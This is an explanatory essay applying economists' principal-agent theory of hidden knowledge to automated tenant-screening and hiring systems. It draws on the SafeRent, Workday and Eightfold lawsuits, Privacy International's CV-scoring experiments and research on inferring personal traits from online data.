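# Hidden knowledge in automated decision systems and their information advantage over the people they evaluate

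## What is hidden knowledge, and who has it over whom?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn data about people into scores, prices, recommendations or decisions. Landlords use them to screen tenants, banks to grant loans, and employers to sort applications. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, the developer is the organisation that builds it, and the decision subject is the person it evaluates. Decision subjects usually see the result but seldom see which data the system used, how much each item counted or what score would have been enough. Economists call this hidden knowledge, meaning that one party acts on facts that another party, whose welfare depends on the action, cannot observe. The second party sees the action but cannot tell whether it was the right one.

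The idea of hidden knowledge is decades older than machine learning. Economists developed it to describe doctors, insurers and factory managers. It needs some adjustment to fit scoring software, mainly because the person being scored often hasn't hired anyone.

### A refused tenant

In 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. In May the company emailed her that a third-party screening service had turned her down. The service, SafeRent, sells landlords a score for each applicant. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), Louis scored 324 and needed at least 443. The 11-page screening report gave her score and a recommendation to decline, but no explanation of how SafeRent had calculated the score, how it had weighed the factors, or what 324 meant.

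Louis had credit card debt and a poor credit score. Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that she appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. A housing voucher, a public subsidy that goes straight to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening.

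Louis and a second applicant, Monica Douglas, sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that SafeRent discloses the broad kinds of data it uses (credit records, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, evictions) but not the specific sources or weights, and that the score ignores vouchers. By this account, landlords know little more than applicants, because they choose a minimum score on a scale from 200 to 800 without knowing how SafeRent calculates the scores. Staff at one property wrote in an email that they pass on the applicant's information and wait for a passing score. When someone fails, they wrote, "We do not know why they were denied", apart from the score being too low.

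No trial tested these allegations. The federal judge in the case let part of the suit against SafeRent go ahead in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), but at that stage a court must accept the alleged facts as true. SafeRent argued that it only scored applicants and that landlords made the decisions. It then settled for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (Pignato, 2025) lists no further developments up to May 2025.

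Louis did not know the weights, and apparently neither did Metropolitan, although it had set the threshold. SafeRent seems to have had no data on the fact Louis thought most telling, that she always paid her rent. Douglas's landlord also used SafeRent, and it reversed its refusal when she appealed. This suggests that Metropolitan's statement that it "cannot" override the score reflected a policy and had little to do with the software, but Louis had no way of finding that out.

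### Characteristics, actions and knowledge

Economists analyse such situations in terms of an agent, who does a task, and a principal, whose interests the task should serve. Stephen Ross, in a 1973 paper that helped to found the field, described the agent as acting for, on behalf of, or as representative of the principal. The agent has an information advantage when it knows facts relevant to the decision that the principal cannot observe.

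Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted these problems into two types. In the first, hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, typically how hard the agent works. The outcome gives only a partial clue, because luck also affects it. In the second, which Arrow called hidden information or hidden knowledge, the agent bases a decision on an observation that the agent does not share. The principal may see the decision but cannot check whether the agent used the observation in the way that best served the principal.

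He also included hidden characteristics in this category, though many later writers treat them as a separate problem. Before signing a contract, for example, buyers of life insurance often have a better idea than the insurer of how likely they are to die young. Hidden knowledge in the narrower sense arises when an agent already working for the principal learns something the principal does not.

A patient can face three kinds of hidden information with a single doctor. Before the first appointment, the patient does not know how competent the doctor is (a hidden characteristic). Later, the patient does not know whether the doctor read the scans carefully (a hidden action). Even if the doctor is competent and careful, the patient hears a recommendation for surgery without knowing what the scans showed (hidden knowledge). Watching the doctor more closely would not help with this last problem,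 because the patient is unsure what the doctor knows and how the doctor uses it.

Tenant screening has the same layers of hidden knowledge. A landlord who buys scores cannot be sure how well they predict anything, an applicant cannot see whether anyone looked at her references, and neither can see how the score was produced.

Some of this information advantage is unavoidable, and even desirable. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, revive Arrow's 1968 remark that people choose an agent for its specialised knowledge, so they can never hope to check its performance completely. Even a trained engineer who takes a car to a garage relies on the mechanic having looked under the hood. Removing the whole advantage would remove the reason for delegating, since a principal who could check everything might as well do the job. A more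 sensible target is partial knowledge, such as enough to notice when the agent is serving someone else.

### An adviser who earns more on plan B

In a made-up example, a financial adviser offers two plans. Plan A suits 70% of clients and plan B suits the other 30%. The adviser knows which plan suits each client, but earns a higher commission on B. An honest adviser recommends the plan that suits the client, while a fully biased one recommends B to everybody.

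Now a client hears "B". An honest adviser would say this if B suited her, and a biased adviser would say it regardless, so she cannot tell which kind of advice she has received. She does learn a little. Suppose she began by thinking honesty and full bias equally likely. A biased adviser says "B" to every client and an honest one to three in ten, so her confidence in the adviser's honesty should fall from 50% to about 23%. The chance that B really suits her is now 46%. That beats the 30% she would have assumed with no advice at all, and it falls far short of the certainty that honest advice would give her. In general, if *p* is the probability of honesty she started with, the chance that B suits her once she has heard "B" is

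0.3 / (1 − 0.7*p*).

Asking the adviser for reasons doesn't help her, because an adviser willing to mislead her about the plan can also mislead her about the reasons.

An auditor with the full client list can detect bias much more easily. An honest adviser recommends B to 30% of clients, while a fully biased one recommends it to all of them. Very few cases are enough to tell these apart, because an honest adviser would recommend B to ten randomly chosen clients in a row only about six times in a million. The auditor can also detect partial bias. If the adviser pushes B on a fraction *b* of the clients who need A, the share told "B" is 0.3 + 0.7*b*, so a share of 44% suggests that one in five clients who need A is being told "B". Among 100 clients, chance alone would rarely move an honest adviser's figure that far, since the standard deviation is under five clients. For all of this, the auditor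 needs to know only that 30% of clients need B, not which plan suits any particular person.

Arrow described the same logic for hidden action, drawing on work by Roy Radner. A principal who keeps a running total over many repetitions can set a penalty threshold that a diligent agent will very probably never cross but a shirking agent will certainly cross eventually. Arrow added that a principal with many agents can compare each one with the average. The auditor could get the 30% figure this way if nobody knew it beforehand, but the comparison fails if all the advisers lean the same way.

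An auditor who only counts recommendations can't tell which of the clients who heard "B" got bad advice. An adviser who keeps the share at exactly 30%, but steers the richest clients to B instead of the ones who need it, passes the test. Honest error can also look like bias. Suppose an honest adviser misjudges one client in ten. Out of 100 clients, 7 of the 70 who need A hear "B", and 3 of the 30 who need B hear "A", which makes 34 recommendations of B. An adviser with perfect judgement who cheats four A clients also makes 34. To tell the two advisers apart, the auditor has to follow up the clients who heard "A", because three of the honest adviser's clients in that group needed B and none of the cheat's did.

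Like the single client, Louis had only her own refusal and no list of other cases. The lawsuit brought her somewhat closer to the auditor's position because it brought together more than 400 Black and Hispanic voucher holders who said they had been denied housing because of their SafeRent scores.

### Who is the principal?

The client in the example hired the adviser. With automated decisions, it is much less obvious whom to treat as the client, and that choice determines whose losses count as a failure of the system.

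For Dowding and Taylor, the principal is the user, the person who delegates a choice to an algorithm or picks a product that contains one. They consider only harms to users, who have at least some say in whether to adopt the system. They call harms to people without any say "algorithmic externalities" and set them aside as important but separate. The user of a tenant-screening score is the landlord, so on this reading Metropolitan was the principal and Louis was a bystander.

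In an earlier analysis, from 2020, E. S. Kim looked inside the organisations. As Dowding and Taylor report it, Kim examined civil servants who depend on private companies to run algorithms for government, corporate managers who depend on computer scientists, and computer scientists who depend on the algorithms they build. Here operators and developers are the principals. These relationships form a chain, and knowledge can go missing at any link. This explains rather well how a landlord can enforce a threshold on a score without understanding the score.

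Another answer is that the public is the principal. The law already forbids landlords, lenders and employers from deciding on certain grounds, so even a private firm in these fields carries out public purposes, but the public sees only its outputs. This view is useful because it gives regulators a reason to distrust a firm that wants to decide alone what to disclose. But the public never negotiated any terms and has no single interest, and people disagree about how far such duties on private firms should extend.

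LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes between the people who build, deploy, use or profit from a system and the people it affects. He does not pick a single principal, and argues that the same system can fit the goals of one group and clash with those of the other. This seems right, since whether the score served Metropolitan is a separate question from whether it served Louis. But calling Louis a principal does not give her what a principal has in the theory.

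In Arrow's basic model, the principal first sets a rule for paying the agent, and the agent accepts or rejects it. Most of the theory is about designing that rule so that the agent's own interest leads it to use its knowledge well. Louis set no such rule, and she could only look for another landlord, whereas the landlord, who paid for the score, could have switched vendors. Agency law makes the same distinction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American restatement, which requires both principal and agent to assent to the relationship. That condition fits a personal AI agent that shops or books flights for its user, but it excludes someone scored by a stranger's software.

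Arrow himself applied the terms "principal" and "agent" broadly. In a car accident, he suggested, the careless driver is the agent and the injured person is the principal, and with pollution society is the principal. He conceded that this may seem an odd use of language. It works because liability law supplies the missing payment rule, which is that whoever does the damage pays for it. The parallel with a refused applicant is imperfect, though, because a collision is visible, while nobody observes whether refusing a tenant was a mistake, since a tenant who never moves in never gets the chance to pay or miss the rent.

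Calling decision subjects principals is therefore mostly a claim about what operators and developers owe them. The claim needs institutions to back it, and the ones that work for users may do little for decision subjects. Dowding and Taylor hope for competition between systems, with reviewers and certifiers to help people choose. That could help a landlord choose a system, but an applicant doesn't get to make that choice.

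### Where the opacity comes from

A decision rule is opaque when the people it affects cannot see it or cannot understand it. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Dowding and Taylor use them to ask what is special about a machine agent.

One source of hidden knowledge is deliberate secrecy. Firms hide their decision rules from competitors, critics, and people who would exploit them, as spammers would exploit a published spam filter. Another source is lack of expertise. Even if all the code and data were public, most people could not understand them, just as most car owners could not follow a full account of how their engine works. The third is scale and complexity. A machine-learning system develops its own way of classifying cases from examples, whether or not people can follow it. Dowding and Taylor give the example of ChatGPT, which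 they say performed about 175 billion calculations to choose each word. Its engineers could in principle trace every calculation, but they lack the time and working memory, and the patterns they found might not match any human concept.

When a system is secret or takes expertise to understand, somebody still knows how it works, but a system may be so complex that nobody does. Dowding and Taylor therefore describe complexity as an absence of information, whereas the usual agency problem is an unequal distribution of it. A system that nobody understands can still be said to "know" something, in the limited sense that its data or computations contain a fact on which the output depends. But no person holds that knowledge as an advantage, and nobody could explain it in understandable terms even if ordered to disclose it.

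A company may keep the reasons for a score secret even when its system is simple enough to explain. The Guardian called SafeRent's product AI-powered, but the company's own marketing, as quoted in the *Amended Complaint*, describes a "rules-based" tool that adds up weighted factors. If that description is accurate, SafeRent could have told Louis what lowered her score.

The hidden knowledge can also be about either the rule or the person. Knowledge of the rule covers the inputs, their weights, the threshold and the outcome that the system tries to predict. Louis knew about her card debt, but not how much it would count against her. Knowledge of the person covers what the system infers about someone from other data. Dowding and Taylor imagine a film service whose user believes she likes action films, when a picture of flames, smoke or damaged buildings better predicts her choices. The service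 then has information about her that she lacks. Telling her either the rule or the inference would leave the other hidden.

Arrow's model of a public utility shows why knowledge about a person is worth money. The utility sells to heavy and light users but cannot tell them apart. If it could, it would charge each type the most that type was willing to pay. Because it cannot, a heavy user can take the offer meant for light users, and the utility has to give her a better deal to keep her from doing so. Her private knowledge of her own demand therefore protects her. A system that infers her type removes that protection and shifts the information advantage from her to the firm.

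### When an information advantage does harm

An information advantage causes harm only when the two sides' interests diverge or the agent makes mistakes. If the adviser earns the same commission on both plans and has sound judgement, the client gets the right plan every time, despite knowing no more than before. When interests do diverge or the agent makes mistakes, the client's ignorance matters because it stops them from noticing.

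The first condition, that interests diverge, can hold for software in a looser sense. Dowding and Taylor accept that algorithms have no interests in the human sense, and by an algorithm's "opportunism" they mean only that its decisions depart from what the principal would prefer. This can result from unintended bias, or from a design that puts the company's revenue ahead of the user, such as one that steers a shop's customers towards goods with higher markups. The company that deploys a program, unlike the program itself, can take advantage of a customer's ignorance on purpose, so they call many algorithms "double agents", which work for the user and the company at once. LaCroix similarly argues that an AI system has no values of its own, only an objective that someone programmed. Since nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly, the system's behaviour may still depart from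 what people want.

The reply succeeds, but it shifts the problem to the people who chose the software's objective and data. If the software has no interests, theirs are the ones worth examining, and the decision subject often cannot see them.

SafeRent's case shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two conditions was at work. The company told landlords that high-scoring tenants help to maximise net operating income. This looks like divergence, because applicants do not share that goal. But the plaintiffs said the score left out a voucher that guaranteed most of the rent. If they were right, the omission looks more like error, because it may have deprived Metropolitan of a reliable tenant as well as Louis of a home. Louis had only a number and a threshold, and could not tell from them which condition applied.

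## What do people not know about the rule that judges them?

Mary Louis at least knew that a company had scored her, what the score was and how far it fell short. Job applicants often know none of this. They upload a CV, are rejected or get no reply, and cannot tell whether a recruiter read it or a program ranked it too low for anyone to open.

A rule's decision parameters are its inputs, weights, threshold and predicted outcome. To use them, an applicant also needs to know first whether the system scored her at all, then whom it compares her with and how often it errs. Each gap in her knowledge prevents her from doing something different.

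| What the applicant does not know | What she cannot do as a result |
|---|---|
| Whether a score exists | Ask about it, or show a court that the software affected her |
| Which data it used | Correct an error, such as a job that belongs to someone else with her name |
| The weights | Work out what to improve, or which errors are worth correcting |
| The threshold | Tell a near miss from a hopeless case, and so decide whether to reapply |
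| The outcome it predicts | Argue that it measures the wrong thing |
| The comparison group | Tell whether she was weak or the field was strong, and so decide where else to apply |
| The error rates | Judge how seriously to take the score, or make a case for human review |

### Finding out whether a score exists

People can know that an employer owns screening software without knowing whether the employer used it on them. *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that employers tended to use such tools before any direct human contact, but only for some types of recruitment and not for every candidate.

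*Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software, now depends partly on this question. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. The company's platform lets employers post jobs and manage applications. He blames its algorithms for more than 100 rejections over seven years, according to *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* (Duffy, 2025). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he had applied. The hour makes it unlikely that a person read the application, but it doesn't show that a model scored it, because an employer can also set a fixed rule that automatically rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about, say, a required licence.

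In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action, which more than 15,000 other applicants have since joined. To belong, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to dissolve the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that there is no evidence this happened to the overwhelming majority of them. The applicants can hardly supply that evidence, since Workday and the employers hold the records.

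Workday also pointed out that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both groups. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants to each group. But the argument does show that people can learn little from a rejection alone.

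The two sides also disagree about whether there is one rule to know. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for all of them whether it disadvantages protected groups. Workday replies that the case concerns three features, which compare a CV with the job posting, measure how well an application fits the opening, and search past applicants for matches to new vacancies. It says two companies built them using different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If Workday is right, an applicant who learned the rule at one employer would still have to learn the next employer's rule.

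No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. A June 2026 order let claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim proceed, but removed a race claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*). The plaintiffs then asked for class status on their wider claims, which Workday opposes, and the judge will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. A Workday spokesperson said that the company's tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

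Even data obtained through the court has left gaps. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. A lawsuit can also end before anyone learns whether a score existed. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) reports that the decisions in two other recent cases show an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether it used AI.

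### What a score out of five leaves out

When Erin Kistler applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025, the web address of the application form contained "eightfold.ai/careers", a clue that a vendor was involved. Eightfold AI, a Californian company, ranks applicants for employers. Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone looks at them. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience, says she got no interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold and had no chance to see or dispute the report about her.

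Much of the complaint's account of the score comes from Eightfold's own publications, so that part is better supported than a bare allegation. The complaint quotes a blog post in which an Eightfold engineer describes the procedure. First, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) measures how closely the applicant's past jobs and skills resemble those in the vacancy. The system can therefore treat a data scientist at an insurer as similar to a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology firm. The software then calculates features such as overlap in skills, fit of seniority, and resemblance to "ideal candidates" and to the hiring manager. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a prediction.

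So Kistler can read an outline of the rule, but not what data it held on her, how much each feature counted or what she scored. Even the outline gives an applicant something to dispute. Eightfold says the score ranks people by "likelihood of success", but its marketing lists interviews, offers and hires among the outcomes used in training. Those outcomes measure success with recruiters, not success at the job. If past recruiters overlooked good people with unusual careers, a model that predicts recruiters' choices well will rank such people too low and still appear accurate.

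The complaint also lists "hireability" as a feature, meaning the chance that the applicant would join a company like this one. An overqualified applicant might lose points because the model predicts she would turn the job down. If she knew that, she could address the concern in one sentence of her cover letter.

The plaintiffs and Eightfold disagree about what data the company collects. The plaintiffs allege that it gathers social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies, though for Kistler herself they claim this only "upon information and belief", meaning they suspect it but cannot yet document it. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that an Eightfold spokesperson denied the allegation to Reuters, saying that the systems rely solely on information from candidates and employers and that "We do not scrape social media and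 the like". According to the complaint, however, the company's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles and mentions inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of the labels at issue. The policy may cover uses other than scoring applicants, so it does not prove the allegation. Until the dispute is settled, an applicant who suspects a mistake in her profile doesn't know which sources to check.

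The applicant also can't easily go elsewhere. CNews' *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian report, cites the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who compares repeated rejection by a system that many companies share to a blacklist. Eightfold, the vendor, describes its score as a match with one particular job, not a fixed rating of the person, which makes a literal blacklist less likely. But a model that wrongly assesses someone's career for one employer could well do the same for the next, and the applicant can't avoid the vendor without knowing which employers use it.

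The case has since moved to federal court. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold asked the judge in April 2026 to dismiss it, arguing that the credit-reporting law behind the suit does not cover software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants provide. The case was still pending in August, when CNews reported that Eightfold called the claims unfounded, and the allegations remain untested.

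### The same CV, scored ten times

Employers can see much more in their accounts on recruitment platforms than applicants learn from a rejection email. In early 2026 the British charity Privacy International signed up as an employer for free trials of two such platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and it published the results in July. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the design. Staff posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using text from the charity's old vacancies. Two staff members each wrote a plain CV and submitted it once to every advert for one of the roles. They then did the same with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from their job histories and the full text of the advert.

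Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same 28% match.

The spread matters most near a threshold. In a later round, the charity set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6, and two of the ten identical legal officer applications fell below that line. Some of these results were wrong, however good the candidate was. If a share *p* of identical applications passes, then either the passes or the failures are mistakes, so the error rate for that candidate is at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which here is 20%. This figure is rough because it is based on only ten applications. It is also a minimum, because a system can be consistently wrong. For example, Manatal's eight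 scores of 28% might all have been too low.

The threshold did not work as set, either. The software left both legal officer applications that scored below 6 uncategorised instead of rejecting them. Several technologist applications scored exactly 2.83, but it put only two of them in the reject folder. The charity suspected a technical fault. An employer who told applicants in good faith that it rejected scores below 6 would therefore have misinformed them.

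The staff could not see the weights even with an employer's account. When they added a requirement on Manatal for proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Perhaps the software counted a CV written in English as proof of English, which would be sensible, but the platform did not explain the increase.

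The CVs that ChatGPT wrote did better on both platforms. Talenteria never scored the technologist's own CV above 3.3 or the ChatGPT version below 4.4, even though the ChatGPT version had a placeholder where the degree should have been. In its reply to the charity, Talenteria (2026) denied favouring AI-written CVs as such. It said a CV tailored to the wording of an advert may look like a better match because it contains more of the same terms.

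The experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because ChatGPT had the advert to work from and the staff's own CVs were sparse. A third set of CVs, written by people who borrowed the advert's phrases, would have helped. Under any of these explanations, an applicant who described her work accurately in her own words was at a disadvantage she could not have discovered.

The test used two people's CVs on two trial accounts, so the figures are weak evidence about the industry. Talenteria said it had since changed its models and scoring, and that recruiters could now override the match score, which they could not do during the test. Manatal did not respond.

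### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A points formula would have given ten identical CVs the same score. Suppose an employer awards 5 points for each year of relevant experience, 20 for a degree and 10 for a second language, and interviews everyone who scores at least 60. A graduate with six years' experience and a second language scores exactly 60. With five years she would score 55, and if she knew the formula, she could see that she needed one more year. A clerk could check the sum by hand. SafeRent's marketing describes a tool of roughly this kind, and the German credit bureau SCHUFA has published such a formula in full.

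Talenteria uses OpenAI's language models for matching and scoring. In the simplest set-up of this kind, the vendor sends the model the advert, the CV and an instruction, such as to rate the candidate out of 10 for experience, skills and education. The model then generates a reply that includes the number. The instruction lists the criteria but doesn't specify how many years of experience earn a 7, or how far a good degree makes up for missing experience. Those trade-offs come from billions of numerical settings that the model acquired in training, none of which stands for "experience" in the way the 5 does in the formula. Someone who obtained the instruction would therefore still not know the rule.

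Eightfold's system, as its engineer describes it, falls between the two. A language model helps compare the CV with the job, but a separate model then combines a set of named features, so there may at least be weights to disclose.

Models of this kind often choose each piece of text partly at random, which may explain why identical CVs got different scores. The rule can also change between versions of the software. When Privacy International ran its tests, Talenteria used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation and a default set of broad criteria. Talenteria has since moved to the GPT-5 family, and its software now extracts more specific criteria from each job description. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own OpenAI model. Two people may therefore face different rules if they apply for the same job a month apart, or to different employers through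 the same vendor. Advice based on an old rejection could be out of date.

The operator may know little more than the applicant. Recruiters using Talenteria saw a score and a written summary. In one summary, Privacy International read that a candidate who scored 7 out of 10 had less than three years of relevant legal experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score". The summary did not show how much the shortfall had lowered the score. The wording of summaries also varied between identical candidates, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its score. Talenteria's developers know their own instructions, but OpenAI trained the model and never wrote down what makes a good legal officer.

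An applicant who asks for an explanation may also be passed along this chain. *AI in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) reports that when the ICO audited recruitment vendors, it found repeated attempts to shift data protection duties to employers, often through vague or incomplete contracts.

Talenteria argues in its defence that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently, and that software reads every CV in full while a busy recruiter may miss something. This is fair, since recruiters don't work from a written formula either. Privacy International answers that people can at least explain their reasoning. Neither side gives figures on how much recruiters would have disagreed about these CVs, so the comparison remains unresolved.

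A model is easier to test than a recruiter because a tester can give it the same CV a hundred times, change one line, repeat, and compare the averages. This can reveal roughly how much a degree or a career gap counts, even if nobody decided how much it should. But the tester needs the version of the model and the instructions that the employer uses, and applicants have neither.

### Rebuilding the rule from outside

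Chad Markey, an American medical student, suspected that the screening software Cortex had marked him down for absences from medical school, and he tried to test it without having access to it. WIRED reported his story, and the employment-law blog Labor Days retells it. Markey had applied to 82 residency programmes, the hospital posts in which new doctors train. He received rejections while classmates with similar records got interviews. He had taken leave to treat a life-threatening illness, and his application attributed the absences to "personal reasons". Cortex is made by Thalamus, and from July 2025 the AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, had offered it free to every residency programme that used its application service.

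Markey created 6,000 synthetic applicants and used AI coding tools to help reverse-engineer the screening method from the company's patents. In his reconstruction, applicants who accurately described their leave as medical scored far better than those who cited personal reasons.

Thalamus denied algorithmically scoring or ranking any applicants in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to the news site Futurism. The company says on its website that its products do not automatically filter, select or reject applicants. Only five of the 82 programmes confirmed to WIRED that they were not using Cortex, so it is uncertain whether the other 77 were.

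A company may build what it patents differently or not at all, and anyone who reconstructs the software from the patent has to fill in missing details. Markey's experiment therefore supports the limited but useful conclusion that software designed along these lines could penalise people for being discreet about an illness, probably without anyone intending it. By itself, the experiment can't show that Cortex worked this way, that the programmes that rejected him used it, or that the wording was the reason. A human reader might also have reacted badly to an unexplained absence. Labor Days greatly overstates the evidence by treating the reconstruction as proof of why the software rejected him.

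He could not learn the effect of the wording from his real applications either. He would have needed to compare his results with those of a second applicant who was identical except for the description of the leave. Privacy International could create such near-copies because it was acting as the employer.

The reconstruction did turn a vague suspicion into a precise question. If any scoring took place, Thalamus could answer that question by running two such files through the version in use that year. Markey also requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. Such a request is free and may reveal what a company holds about a person, which no reconstruction can show.

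Outsiders have trouble telling whether Cortex even uses AI. Thalamus lists Cortex's standardisation of grades across medical schools among its uses of AI, but states on the same web page that Cortex currently has no AI features in use. The AAMC says that Cortex uses text recognition to extract grades from transcripts and AI for some other reading. These statements may date from different times or reflect different definitions of AI.

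For an applicant, the label may matter less than what the reviewer saw. Physicians at a national meeting had noticed applicants' grades changing in Cortex. The company's chief executive attributed this to a display fault that occurred when users clicked too fast. If a reviewer rejected an applicant while looking at the wrong grade, the company could still truthfully say that its software had never scored that applicant.

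## What can a system infer about a person, and can the person check it?

An applicant can correct an error in her grades by sending her transcript. She has no similar document to send if software wrongly infers from other data that she is an introvert, one of the labels at issue in the Eightfold lawsuit. Some inferences concern facts she knows, such as her age. Others concern her character or what she will do next year, and there may not yet be a fact to check them against.

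### From Likes to probabilities

A conventional inference system learns from people whose traits are already on record. For *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), more than 58,000 volunteers provided their Facebook Likes, demographic details and results from several psychometric tests. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Likes to predict the demographic details and test results.

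The researchers first condensed the Likes into a smaller set of patterns, since people who like one page tend to like certain others. They then used regression to estimate a weight for each pattern, which is how much it raised or lowered the chance of each trait. To predict a trait for a new person, the model uses only their Likes. It adds up the weights of their patterns and converts the total into a probability.

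A system can use a signal to infer something about a person even if nobody knows why the signal works. The University of Cambridge, where Kosinski and Stillwell worked, reported strong links between liking curly fries and having a high IQ, and between liking a page called "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are" and not smoking. Someone trying to work out what her own Likes reveal would be unlikely to think of these links.

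According to a summary from the Data Science Lab, a research group, the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay from straight men in 88%. Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy by taking pairs of people, one from each group, and counting how often the model gives the right one the higher score. A model can do well on this measure and still label many people wrongly. Suppose one person in twenty has some trait, a model scores 88% on this measure, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the model flags enough people to find half of those with the trait, only about one in three of the people it flags will have it.

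### One employee and three signals

In a made-up example, an employer's software estimates which employees are looking for another job. It has learned from past records that 20% of employees are looking at any time, and how often job-seekers and other employees show three signals.

| Signal | Job-seekers who show it | Other employees who show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photo on a professional networking site | 40% | 20% | 2 |
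| Several single days off in two months | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| No training courses booked | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. Before seeing any signal, the software puts the odds that an employee is looking at 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. For an employee who shows all three signals, it multiplies:

0.25 × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 correspond to a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. The strongest signal alone would have given only 43%, so combining three weak signals allows a fairly confident conclusion.

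If the 69% is exactly right, then among 100 employees with this pattern, 69 are job-hunting and 31 are not. If the manager's screen shows only the words "likely leaver", the label is false for those 31, even though the model's estimate for the group is correct. The 31 employees, who know they are not looking, are unaware that the label exists.

The multiplication also assumes that the signals are independent, both among job-seekers and among everyone else, and they may not be. If everybody who takes the single days off also misses the training, perhaps because the courses need a full week's attendance, then the lack of bookings adds nothing once the software has counted the days off. The odds should then be 1.5 and the probability 60%, but the software would still report 69%. If the new photo also always went with the days off, the software would report the same 69%, although the probability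 would be only 43% and the "likely leaver" would be more likely to stay than leave.

A model that estimates all its weights together can learn to count overlapping signals only once, and condensing the Likes into patterns partly does this. But the model learns only the overlaps in its training data. If the company starts running week-long courses after the model has learned its weights, it will count the same absences twice.

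### Guessing from text

Language models can infer personal details without a special set of labelled examples. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and worked out by hand details such as the writers' age, sex, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best, GPT-4, matched the human answer 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. In one of the paper's illustrative comments, the writer complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The team estimated that using a model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than using human labellers.

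These numbers come from people who had already revealed a lot about themselves. The team took comments from forums it expected to contain personal details, and tested only on answers that the human labeller was at least quite certain of. It did not check those answers with the people who wrote the comments.

A far newer model did much less well on a stricter test. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used conversations between chatbots and people who had stated their own details. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven attributes from one conversation at a time, with its extended reasoning switched off. Over 7,481 conversations, Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group on only two attributes, gender (59 against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). On education it scored 33, while always guessing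 the most common group would have scored 60.

The amount of text and the choice of people probably explain much of the gap between these results. Years of comments reveal a lot about a person's schooling, which a single chat about a controversial topic may not. An assistant that can read someone's emails, and perhaps infer her wealth from them, has material closer to the Reddit profiles than to the single chat.

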